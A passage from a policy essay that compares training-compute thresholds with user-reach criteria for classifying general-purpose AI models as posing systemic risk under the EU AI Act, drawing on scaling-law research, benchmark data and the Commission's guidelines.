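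The buffer helps providers plan, but it worsens the other problem by delaying the duties further. Under the Digital Services Act, companies update their user numbers every six months, and the Commission allowed four months for compliance after designating ChatGPT in 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. On a similar timetable, a model that became popular at once could be ten months old, and its developer might already have replaced it, before any extra duty applied. That doesn't count the time the Commission needs to decide.

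Duties triggered by a model's impact would start only after its release. A law could reduce this problem by also applying the duties to the successors of any model that had crossed the threshold, since a company with a hundred million users can expect them to move to its next version. The Stanford proposal attached the duties to individual models and had no such rule. Even with one, a new developer's first widely used model would be trained and released without the extra duties.

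How much the delay matters depends on the harm. If a popular chatbot gives slanted answers about politics, its developer can correct the next version, and the damage in the early months will be limited. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a duty that begins ten months after release comes too late. Safeguards added to a downloadable model after release also come too late, because the developer can't recall the copies.

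### Whether anyone can count a model's users

In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, published a month before Bommasani's post, Google objected to judging models by their number of users. It argued that a model with few users can have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors, that people with bad intentions will seek out a harmful tool even if it is unpopular, and that millions may use a model for trivial tasks. It accepted that wider deployment might make harm from known risks more likely, but held that risk comes from a model's harmful capabilities.

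The point about bad intentions is the hardest to answer. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks is dangerous even with only a hundred users, and no measure of reach would identify it. The point about critical sectors is weaker against the Stanford version, which would count high-risk systems as well as users.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, dispute the point about trivial use. Their study, which the Commission's research centre published without endorsing it, deals with harms that exist only because many people use the same model. A slight political slant, gender stereotyping or a repeated error about climate change does little in one conversation but may shift opinion across millions, even if the model isn't advanced. The researchers think such harms are "almost certainly materialising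 right now", but they support this with hypothetical examples and no measurements. They accept that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe.

The two sides had different harms in mind. A count of users is of little use to someone worried mainly about cyberattacks and weapons, as is a count of training operations to someone worried about bias and misinformation.

Google's other objection was that many firms build the same model into many products, making it unclear how anyone could count the model's users. Bommasani agreed that this was the main weakness of his proposal and suggested using the declarations in the EU database to address it. He thought even an imperfect count might be good enough, as the count of platform users is for the Digital Services Act.

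Röttger and colleagues worked out how authorities might count a model's users directly. A company that offers a model through a website or app would report each month how many registered users sent it more than a set number of requests. For visitors without an account, the company would count internet addresses. Companies that offer the model through an API, an interface that lets other software use it, would report the number of account holders. Because one API customer may be an app with a million users, the app's operator would have to report too. The authorities would then add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues accept some double counting, which they consider negligible.

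The study rejects easier ways of counting users. Downloads, online mentions and search traffic measure popularity, but they don't show how many Europeans use a model in a given month. Surveys fail because the Act regulates models, and ChatGPT users often don't know which model is answering them. This leaves reports from the companies, and the study does not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand them. Two years after Bommasani's complaint, the study still found "very little public information" on user numbers.

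Their definition of reach also excludes people who never interact with the model themselves. A job applicant whom a ranking tool rejects isn't counted as a user, even though she may have missed out on the job because of it. The Stanford group's count of high-risk systems would at least have included the tool.

Counting users is much easier when one company runs the whole service. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation covers the search function, "only a slice" of ChatGPT's use. The designation also leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, so it doesn't resolve Google's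 question about models.

### What the final Act took over

The Stanford group had proposed reach as the main test, with compute as a fallback. The negotiators in effect reversed that order, putting compute first and leaving reach to the Commission's decisions on individual models.

Annex XIII keeps reach as a factor through two criteria, the number of registered business users and the number of registered end users. A model is presumed to meet the first at 10,000 users. The Digital Markets Act also uses 10,000, but its threshold is for active business users. Together with compute, the two criteria cover the three quantities that the DIGITAL SME Alliance had suggested.

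Both criteria refer to registered users, which works for companies that sell access through accounts. People who download a model and run it themselves don't register with anyone, so the criteria would miss much of the use of a model like Stable Diffusion. The business criterion may also count too many firms, because it would arguably include one that opened an account and never used the model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not include the proposed declaration of dependencies. Its registration form for providers of high-risk systems has 13 items, and none is the name of the underlying model. Providers must describe any pre-trained systems they took from others, but only in their technical documentation, which is not part of the public database.

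The Act is also unclear about whether reach alone is enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under Recital 111, a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". However, Article 3 defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. If the Commission designated a model purely for its popularity, the provider would therefore have a reasonable argument against the designation in court.

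Even an undisputed designation might do little about the harms that come from wide use. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main types of systemic risk in the third draft of the code of practice, from 2025, all stemmed from advanced capabilities, while discrimination and risks to democratic processes were on a secondary list. They thought providers could still address bias through most of their duties, for instance by including tests for it in their risk reports, but that red-teaming and protecting a model's parameters mainly address the dangers of advanced capabilities.

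## The case for compute as a first filter

The strongest defence of the EU's threshold starts from the fact that a company knows a model's training compute before the model is finished or released, whereas a performance test needs a finished model and a count of users needs a released one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, sets out this defence in most detail. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, 2025), a longer article for lawyers, shares Heim as an author, so the two works are not independent support for each other.

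These researchers argue that a regulator can't examine every model, so it needs to choose which ones to examine, and that compute is currently the best way to do so. None of them claims that the number of operations used to train a model measures how dangerous it is.

### What the count offers a regulator

Heim and Koessler link training compute to danger in three steps. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors usually do better at real tasks, such as programming. More capable models can do more harm, partly because people can misuse them for worse purposes and partly because more people rely on them when they fail. The number of parameters is a weaker guide, because a developer can raise it with a mixture-of-experts design, or remove some parameters after training, without changing the model's abilities much. Training compute also reflects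 how much text the model was trained on, which the number of parameters does not.

Training compute is a single number that a developer can work out from its own plans. To classify models by ability, an official would first have to choose a test. In 2024 there were at least three rival benchmarks for mathematics alone, and a small change in a question's wording could change a model's score.

No standard method for measuring training compute existed when either work appeared. Heim and Koessler thought the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the Act uses the number as a boundary, and near the boundary the choice of method can decide how the law classifies a model. They also advised the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations". President Biden's executive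 order in effect did this by including integer arithmetic. The Act uses the narrower term, so on a literal reading a run that used only integer arithmetic would not count.

A company that plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and has collected 12 trillion tokens of text can calculate before training that the run will take about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company should make this estimate before the main run starts and include the figure and the method in its notification. If the estimate were 8 × 10^24 instead, the company would not have to notify yet but should keep monitoring its actual compute use.

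Heim and Koessler value compute as a filter because a company can estimate it in advance and put strong security in place before training a model that someone might want to steal. Bommasani of Stanford CRFM, who preferred to measure impact, agreed that compute has this advantage over evaluations and user numbers. Researchers have tried to forecast a model's abilities before training, but Heim and Koessler consider the forecasts unreliable because forecasters disagree so much.

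An outsider can also check the count without seeing the model, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and the speed of each chip is public. In one example, the Commission puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that the chips average half of it. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 8,000 chips for a month. A customer that bought only one million H100 hours can't have passed the threshold with them, even at full speed. An invoice for six million hours doesn't show that the customer passed it, because the hours could have gone to hundreds of small training jobs instead of one large one. To check a claim about a model's abilities, an outsider needs access to the model, which developers have been reluctant to give.

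The Act makes little use of this advantage. It requires the model's provider to notify but gives cloud companies no role, and when a firm trains in its own data centres, there are no outside seller's invoices to confirm the figure. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, but the rule's future became uncertain when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

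Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game. A developer can train its model to do badly on a benchmark and lose little else. To stay below 10^25 operations, it has to train with less compute, which gives it a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Better methods can make up for the loss, and Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than evasion, but the regulator still faces a capable model below the threshold. Moving the training abroad wouldn't help a developer, since the Act applies to any model placed on the EU market, wherever its provider is established.

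Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024, counting only chip rental for the final run and assuming a low rental rate. At the same rate, but with the chips running at half speed, the run would cost about $10 million. Most university laboratories can't pay that, but a well-funded start-up can. The price is falling, because a dollar has been buying twice as many operations about every two years. On that trend, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.6 million in 2026.

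California's legislature tried to solve this problem in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute cost over $100 million. The EU AI Act has no cost condition. User numbers would be a poorer guide to a developer's resources than compute, because a small company can have a very popular product.

Heim and Koessler rated compute and alternative metrics on these properties. The table shows part of their ranking. They call it a first pass, and it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A risk estimate is an expert assessment of how likely a model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

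| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training | Ease of outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
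| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Heim and Koessler rank compute below evaluations on how well it tracks risk, but highest on how easily developers can measure it, outsiders can check it and everyone can know it in advance. They rate user numbers as equally easy to measure, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding by Röttger and colleagues that companies publish very little about their user numbers. On these ratings, the main advantage of compute over user numbers is that it can be known earlier, which matters less for harms that build up slowly after release.

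### How the two stages would work

Under the defenders' design, a company whose model passes the threshold must notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler justify this by arguing that a crude measure should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, while burdensome and lasting duties should depend on measures that track risk more closely. Pistillo and colleagues describe the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

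Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the regulator in advance and protects the parameters during training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Specialists then test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The company may relax its security if the model couldn't, but has to add safeguards that match the danger if it could. A developer whose model took 3 × 10^23 operations doesn't have to do any of this.

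Other regulators already use simple measures as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a fixed level, and studies the risk thoroughly only if it does. EU data-protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale", which most member states define by the number of people whose data an organisation handles.

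A compute threshold can greatly reduce the number of models a regulator has to examine. Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained with over 10^23 operations. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported crossing 10^25. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that level, and there may have been a handful more. A regulator using the 10^25 threshold would have examined those few models and almost none of the others.

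Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after the Californian veto, defends compute thresholds against critics who would measure every model's dangerous capabilities directly. It argues that such a rule would require thousands of evaluations, most of them on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that only the largest companies could easily afford them.

The article also argues that dangerous abilities no model yet has, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon, will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the leading companies were planning still larger runs. It proposes a threshold between the compute used to train GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5. Companies would test every model above the threshold, and if the tests found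 nothing dangerous, regulators would raise it for the next generation.

This argument can be right even if compute is a poor guide to which of two mid-sized models is more dangerous, as long as the next new danger appears among the models trained with the most compute. It also supports a different rule from the EU's. A threshold meant to catch the first appearance of a danger should be set just above the compute used to train the best existing models and rise with it, whereas GPT-4 had probably passed 10^25 before the EU adopted that figure. The article leaves open what should happen when models trained with less compute later acquire the same abilities.

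### Objections the filter answers and those it doesn't

The two-stage design uses the count of operations only to select models for examination, which answers Google's complaint that the count doesn't measure risk. If the filter selects a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary examination.

A dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage, so critics are right to worry about small models. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug research. When researchers had it search for the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents.

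MegaSyn is a poor argument against the Act's threshold in particular, because it only designs molecules and the chapter on general-purpose models wouldn't cover it at any threshold. A small general-purpose model with an unusual ability or a very large number of users is a more relevant case. The European Commission acknowledged in December 2024 that models below the threshold might pose systemic risk through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). Heim and Koessler suggest adding user numbers to catch the most widely used models. Transformer accepts that compute thresholds do little about non-consensual sexual images or racial bias, and would leave those to other rules.

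Heim and Koessler acknowledge weaknesses in their three steps. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and abilities sometimes appear suddenly instead of improving steadily with scale. The last step, from ability to harm, also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and how well society has prepared. A given amount of compute could therefore become less dangerous over time even if the models stayed the same. Greater ability can also reduce some risks, because more accurate models make fewer mistakes. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. They conclude that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". It could become a worse proxy if the large first training run mattered less for a model's final abilities, a change they expected to be gradual.

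The AI Office came to a similar view in a working document of spring 2025, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The office was looking for other measures that would be fairly easy to use. Wouter Seinen, a partner at the firm, called the admission "an understatement" and said it was unclear how the Commission would audit the figures. He added that counting floating-point operations would make little sense for a model trained on a quantum computer.

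In the guidelines that followed in July, the Commission repeated the phrase "imperfect proxy" but called a compute threshold "the most suitable approach at present". Both texts concerned the lower threshold the Commission uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It had proposed 10^22 operations and settled on 10^23, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The admission that compute is an imperfect proxy applies equally to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, since the measure is the same.

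Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter while accepting that it is only a crude predictor, so its crudeness doesn't defeat their argument. But under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and of systemic risk. Anyone who relies on Heim and Koessler's argument has to accept that it doesn't support that stronger claim.

### How closely the Act follows this design

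Heim and Koessler judged that the Act used its threshold mostly as they recommended. Notification, evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting all produce information about a model, which is the purpose of a filter. But a provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must also mitigate systemic risks and protect the model against theft, and these duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, before any findings are in. Biden's executive order was closer to a pure filter because it required companies to report their security measures and safety test results, but not to take the measures or run the tests.

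The argument for using compute as a first filter supports the Act's security duty fairly well, because a company can't undo the theft of a model, and the theft may happen before anyone has tested what the model can do. Heim and Koessler therefore accept precautions triggered by compute, as long as the company may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

The duty to mitigate is harder to justify, because defenders of compute as a first filter say that compute alone generally shouldn't determine which safeguards a company needs. They suggest that the code of practice could sort models above the threshold by their test results and set stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The Commission's guidelines are compatible with this approach, since they call for measures "proportionate to the systemic risks". A provider whose tests found little risk would then have little to mitigate, although it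 would still have to pay for assessing the model throughout its life. If neither the code nor the Commission made such distinctions, compute would in effect determine the safeguards, and the filter argument would no longer support the rule.

A compute filter also needs a way to release harmless models. Heim and Koessler took the right to rebut the presumption to mean that a provider could stop evaluating a model, and drop its extra security, once tests had shown that it posed no systemic risk. Under the stricter 2025 guidelines, all the duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Those arguments must be substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, and safeguards don't count.

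A provider can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet, to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, which should make the case easier for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26. The defenders' second stage would instead test for dangerous abilities, so a model that equals the most advanced ones but has no such abilities would pass that test and fail the Commission's. The guidelines don't rule out other arguments for such a model, but they give no example of one that would succeed.

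The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, which a pure filter would exclude. The AI Office can request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, which may help it find candidates. Many freely available open-source models are exempt from that documentation duty unless they already count as posing systemic risk, so the office has the least information about models that nobody can recall after release.

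Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties need a higher threshold, so that they fall on fewer companies. A law could instead have several thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues mention a 2024 American bill that would have required developers to register smaller models and run benchmark tests on them, and to have a safety plan and a permit for larger ones. The EU's two thresholds don't phase in the systemic-risk duties this way. Providers normally have the same basic duties on documentation and copyright for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations as for one trained with 2 × 10^23. At 1.1 × 10^25, they take on all the systemic-risk duties at once.

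## Does training compute predict capability or harm?

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold by linking training compute to prediction error, error to capability, and capability to harm. Each link adds noise. If, for illustration, the three correlations were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the noise at each link were independent, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.3. Critics and defenders agree that the later links are weaker, but disagree about whether compute still predicts harm well enough to base a rule on it.

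### What scaling laws establish

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, and its *loss* is high when it gives little probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C, L ∝ C^(−a). With an exponent of 0.05, roughly the value they measured, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). The relation is regular enough for a developer to train a series of small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. Stanford CRFM accepted that compute is "robustly predictive" of accuracy on this training objective, and expected similar laws to hold for models that don't handle text.

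Sara Hooker, who headed the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She accepts, with reservations, that scaling laws predict a model's loss (its prediction error). Other researchers have had trouble reproducing some results under slightly different assumptions about the data. Many of the laws also rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a whole model, which is expensive.

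### From smaller errors to new abilities

A regulator can't tell from an 11% lower loss whether the model can now find a flaw in a bank's software. Useful tasks often take many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result, so steady improvement in each step looks like an ability that arrives suddenly. If a task takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%.

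Heim and Koessler think that at least some of the reported jumps in capability result from how people measure it, because they tend to score a mathematics answer as either right or wrong. A smoother measure could in principle make the jumps predictable, but they admit that finding the right one is hard. They also note that on some of the tasks where larger models did worse, still larger ones did better again.

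Hooker draws a harsher conclusion from the same literature. Performance at writing code has followed a predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have scaled erratically. A developer using a scaling law to decide how much data to buy for the next run needs to forecast only a short way ahead, but a legislator needs a precise forecast over a much longer range, which Hooker calls "exactly the type of extrapolation we are currently worst at".

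This is a serious objection to the belief that a particular danger appears at 10^25 operations. But a first filter only requires that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The rest of Hooker's evidence is meant to show that this tendency is also breaking down.

### Small models that overtake large ones

Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. For each day, she took the best submitted model with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Over two years, the average score of these models rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. She also found that a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. Falcon 180B did worse than Llama-3 8B, and BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, did worse than Aya 23 8B, which has about 4.5% as many.

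These comparisons rank models by parameters, whereas the Act counts operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than twice the figure for the far larger GPT-3. Developers were also training small models for longer. Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, so a Llama 3 model took seven or eight times the compute of a Llama 2 model of the same size. Part of the rise from 38.59% to 77.15% therefore comes from more compute.

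Hooker's explanation for the rest is better supported. Developers who remove duplicates and poor material from their data can get the same result by training on less text, which takes fewer operations. New architectures also change the relation between compute and capability. Forecasts based on the networks in use before 2012 would have been useless once convolutional networks, a design suited to images, took over computer vision. She expects another such break because today's networks learn inefficiently. Training shows them every example equally often and minimises the average error, so they learn common patterns early and need much more compute to learn rare ones.

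That last argument may help the defenders. If extra compute mostly adds rare knowledge, and if the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is rare in the training text, that knowledge would appear first in large models. Hooker doesn't consider this. Heim and Koessler accept that compute would become a less useful measure if something replaced deep learning.

Hooker concluded that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She would adjust the threshold according to the models released each year, and replace the single number with an index of several measures. If governments fear biological weapons, for example, the index should include tests of biological knowledge as well as a measure of general performance, such as how people rank a model's open-ended answers. She also wants governments to state which risks concern them and to standardise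 how training compute is counted. For a mixture-of-experts model, she asks whether the total should include every expert or only those active when the model answers. This is less of a problem than she suggests when the experts are trained together, because multiplying the number of active parameters by all training tokens already covers the work done on every expert. It remains a problem for an ensemble, in which a developer trains several models separately and then combines them.

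Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and describes existing regulations inaccurately. The second criticism is partly right for the EU, because Annex XIII already lists most of what an index would contain, including benchmarks and numbers of users. However, the Commission uses the annex to make decisions about individual models, not to sort all of them.

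### One number for text, images and biology

Bommasani objected in 2023 that a single compute threshold can't suit every kind of model. A threshold high enough to pick out the leading language models will probably include no image models. Stable Diffusion, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^22 operations, falls below even the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

Hooker adds that models for computer code and biology usually need less compute than general language models, while multilingual models need more, because each additional language takes up part of the model's capacity. A model trained to serve speakers of Estonian and Maltese, both official EU languages, as well as English could cross the 10^25 threshold even if it is weaker in English than a rival model below the threshold.

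Separate thresholds for each kind of model would answer the objection, and President Biden's executive order set one of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that figure by a factor of six without presenting a clearly different risk from its predecessors. She also points out that developers could avoid the rule by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were unsure that separate thresholds would work in biology, because data quality matters more there and specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so the rule would cover too many laboratories.

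The Act avoids most of the biological difficulty because its upper tier covers only general-purpose models, but the difficulty with images remains.

### Test scores set against compute

Defenders reply that the most capable models have still been among those trained with the most compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, checked the general tendency on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. On GPQA, most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations did little or no better than random guessing, and above that level scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models also did better than older ones trained with equal compute.

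The table shows some of the pairs in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Version of | Estimated operations | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 32% | 18% |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | 1.8 × 10^24 | not listed | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% | 23% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% | 22% |
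| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% | 45% |

Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B were released three months apart with the same estimated training compute, but their MATH scores differ by 17 points. In Denain's trend, a gain of that size corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on MATH with about a twelfth of the training compute.

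Epoch AI's GPQA list also allows a rough test of the Act's 10^25 threshold. It has compute estimates for 20 models, five of them above the threshold. The median score is 36% for those five and 32% for the other 15. Llama 3.1-405B has both the highest score and the most compute of the 20, as defenders of the threshold would expect. But three models below the threshold each scored at least as high as four of the five above it, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for any of the models that outscored Llama 3.1-405B, such as OpenAI's o1-preview at 70%. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so even GPT-4 might not have crossed the threshold, and the estimate for Mistral Large is based on a press report of its training cost.

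Compute predicts scores much better when the training recipe stays the same. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates the effect of extra pre-training compute on scores from eight Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, scored on or above that trend. So the scatter in the table comes mostly from differences in recipe and release date. A regulator faces the same differences, because the rule has to sort models from many companies over several years.

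Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports that general capabilities are "strongly correlated with training compute and release date". The largest training runs grew every year, so it is hard to tell how much of the correlation is due to compute. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader noticed that the best freely downloadable models seemed to need about a tenth of the compute of the best closed ones. The reply was that this probably reflected missing data, because few compute figures exist for closed models, especially recent ones. Developers can also tune their models to benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do so more aggressively, which would overstate the capabilities of the models that critics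 of compute cite.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 broke this pattern and was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding.

The cause was a change in the training that follows pre-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. New techniques for teaching models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total.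 Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough and says it varies with the benchmark.

Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all, but a saving of that size within about a year is hard to call gradual. In the 2.5 years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used for the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Some of the models from those runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat rival companies' best models. Yet the top score on the capabilities index rose 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

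This is good evidence against using compute to rank the leading models. It is weaker evidence against the threshold, because GPT-5 would have had to use less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute to fall below 10^25. Epoch AI also expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods at a larger scale. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so capability still required a great deal of compute, although much of it went into experiments that are not counted as part of the final run.

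The reasoning model R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, is the harder case for defenders of the threshold. It has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Even if its later training had used as much compute again, the total would be only two-thirds of the threshold. DeepSeek's own tests put R1 level with OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of the time, in mathematics and coding. If those results are right, R1 came close to meeting the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities without triggering the presumption, and the Commission would have to identify it through benchmarks or its power to designate.

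### How fast a fixed count loses its meaning

A compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the performance achievable with that number keeps changing. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of r each year, a result that once took 10^25 operations will take 10^25 / r^t after t years.

| Years later | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
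| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, so the last row describes the end of 2026. On the faster assumption, a developer could by then match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations while using fewer than 10^23, the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose. On the slower assumption, that would take a little over four years from December 2023. If renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $3.6 million in 2026, renting them for the final training run would cost around $130,000 on the slower assumption and $17,000 on the faster one.

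The slower rate is close to an estimate by Besiroglu, who studies the economics of computing. He found that better methods had doubled "effective compute" about every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), though he warned of large error bars. He estimates that larger training runs explained perhaps two-thirds of the gains in performance between 2014 and 2023, and that better algorithms, data and scaling choices explained the rest. The 2.8 figure covers pre-training only. According to estimates he cites, techniques applied afterwards can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by anywhere from 2 to 50. The sixfold rate is an assumption, included to show how much depends on the rate chosen.

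Comparisons between individual models give more extreme results. Gemma 2 27B came out a year after the version of GPT-4 in the table and scored slightly better on MATH with a tenth of the compute. On GPQA, the smaller Gemma 2 9B came within one point of GPT-4 with about a fiftieth of the compute. These comparisons combine the effects of better pre-training, later fine-tuning, tuning to the benchmark and noise, and a GPQA score of 33% doesn't separate models well when guessing gives 25%. Still, they suggest that threefold a year is a cautious figure for what users see.

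Whether this erosion matters depends on which danger the threshold is meant to catch. If a 2023 model could already help someone build a weapon, a later model with the same ability poses the same danger even if it was trained with less compute, and the threshold misses more such models every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that abilities that appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model that only equals GPT-4 in 2026 no longer qualifies. By that standard, the threshold fails only when a model near the current frontier falls below it, as R1 seems to have done.

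### From ability to harm

Bommasani wrote in November 2023 that he knew of no demonstration that compute robustly predicts even the results of risk evaluations. Compute also can't account for how a developer distributes a model, which strongly influences the model's effects on society.

Hooker's employer, the language-model company Cohere, published a shorter version of her essay for policymakers in the same month. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) concentrates on this last link. A model of any size can produce hateful text if it was trained on hateful text. The same model also poses different risks depending on whether it searches a historical archive or summarises patients' notes for a hospital. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage without asking whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a loose wire. The comparison works as an objection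 to treating compute as a measure of harm, but it works less well for harms that need no product around the model, such as help with writing malware.

Cohere also carelessly claimed in its summary that no existing model was likely to meet the current thresholds. By Heim and Koessler's count that month, one developer had already reported passing 10^25, and outside estimates put several others above it.

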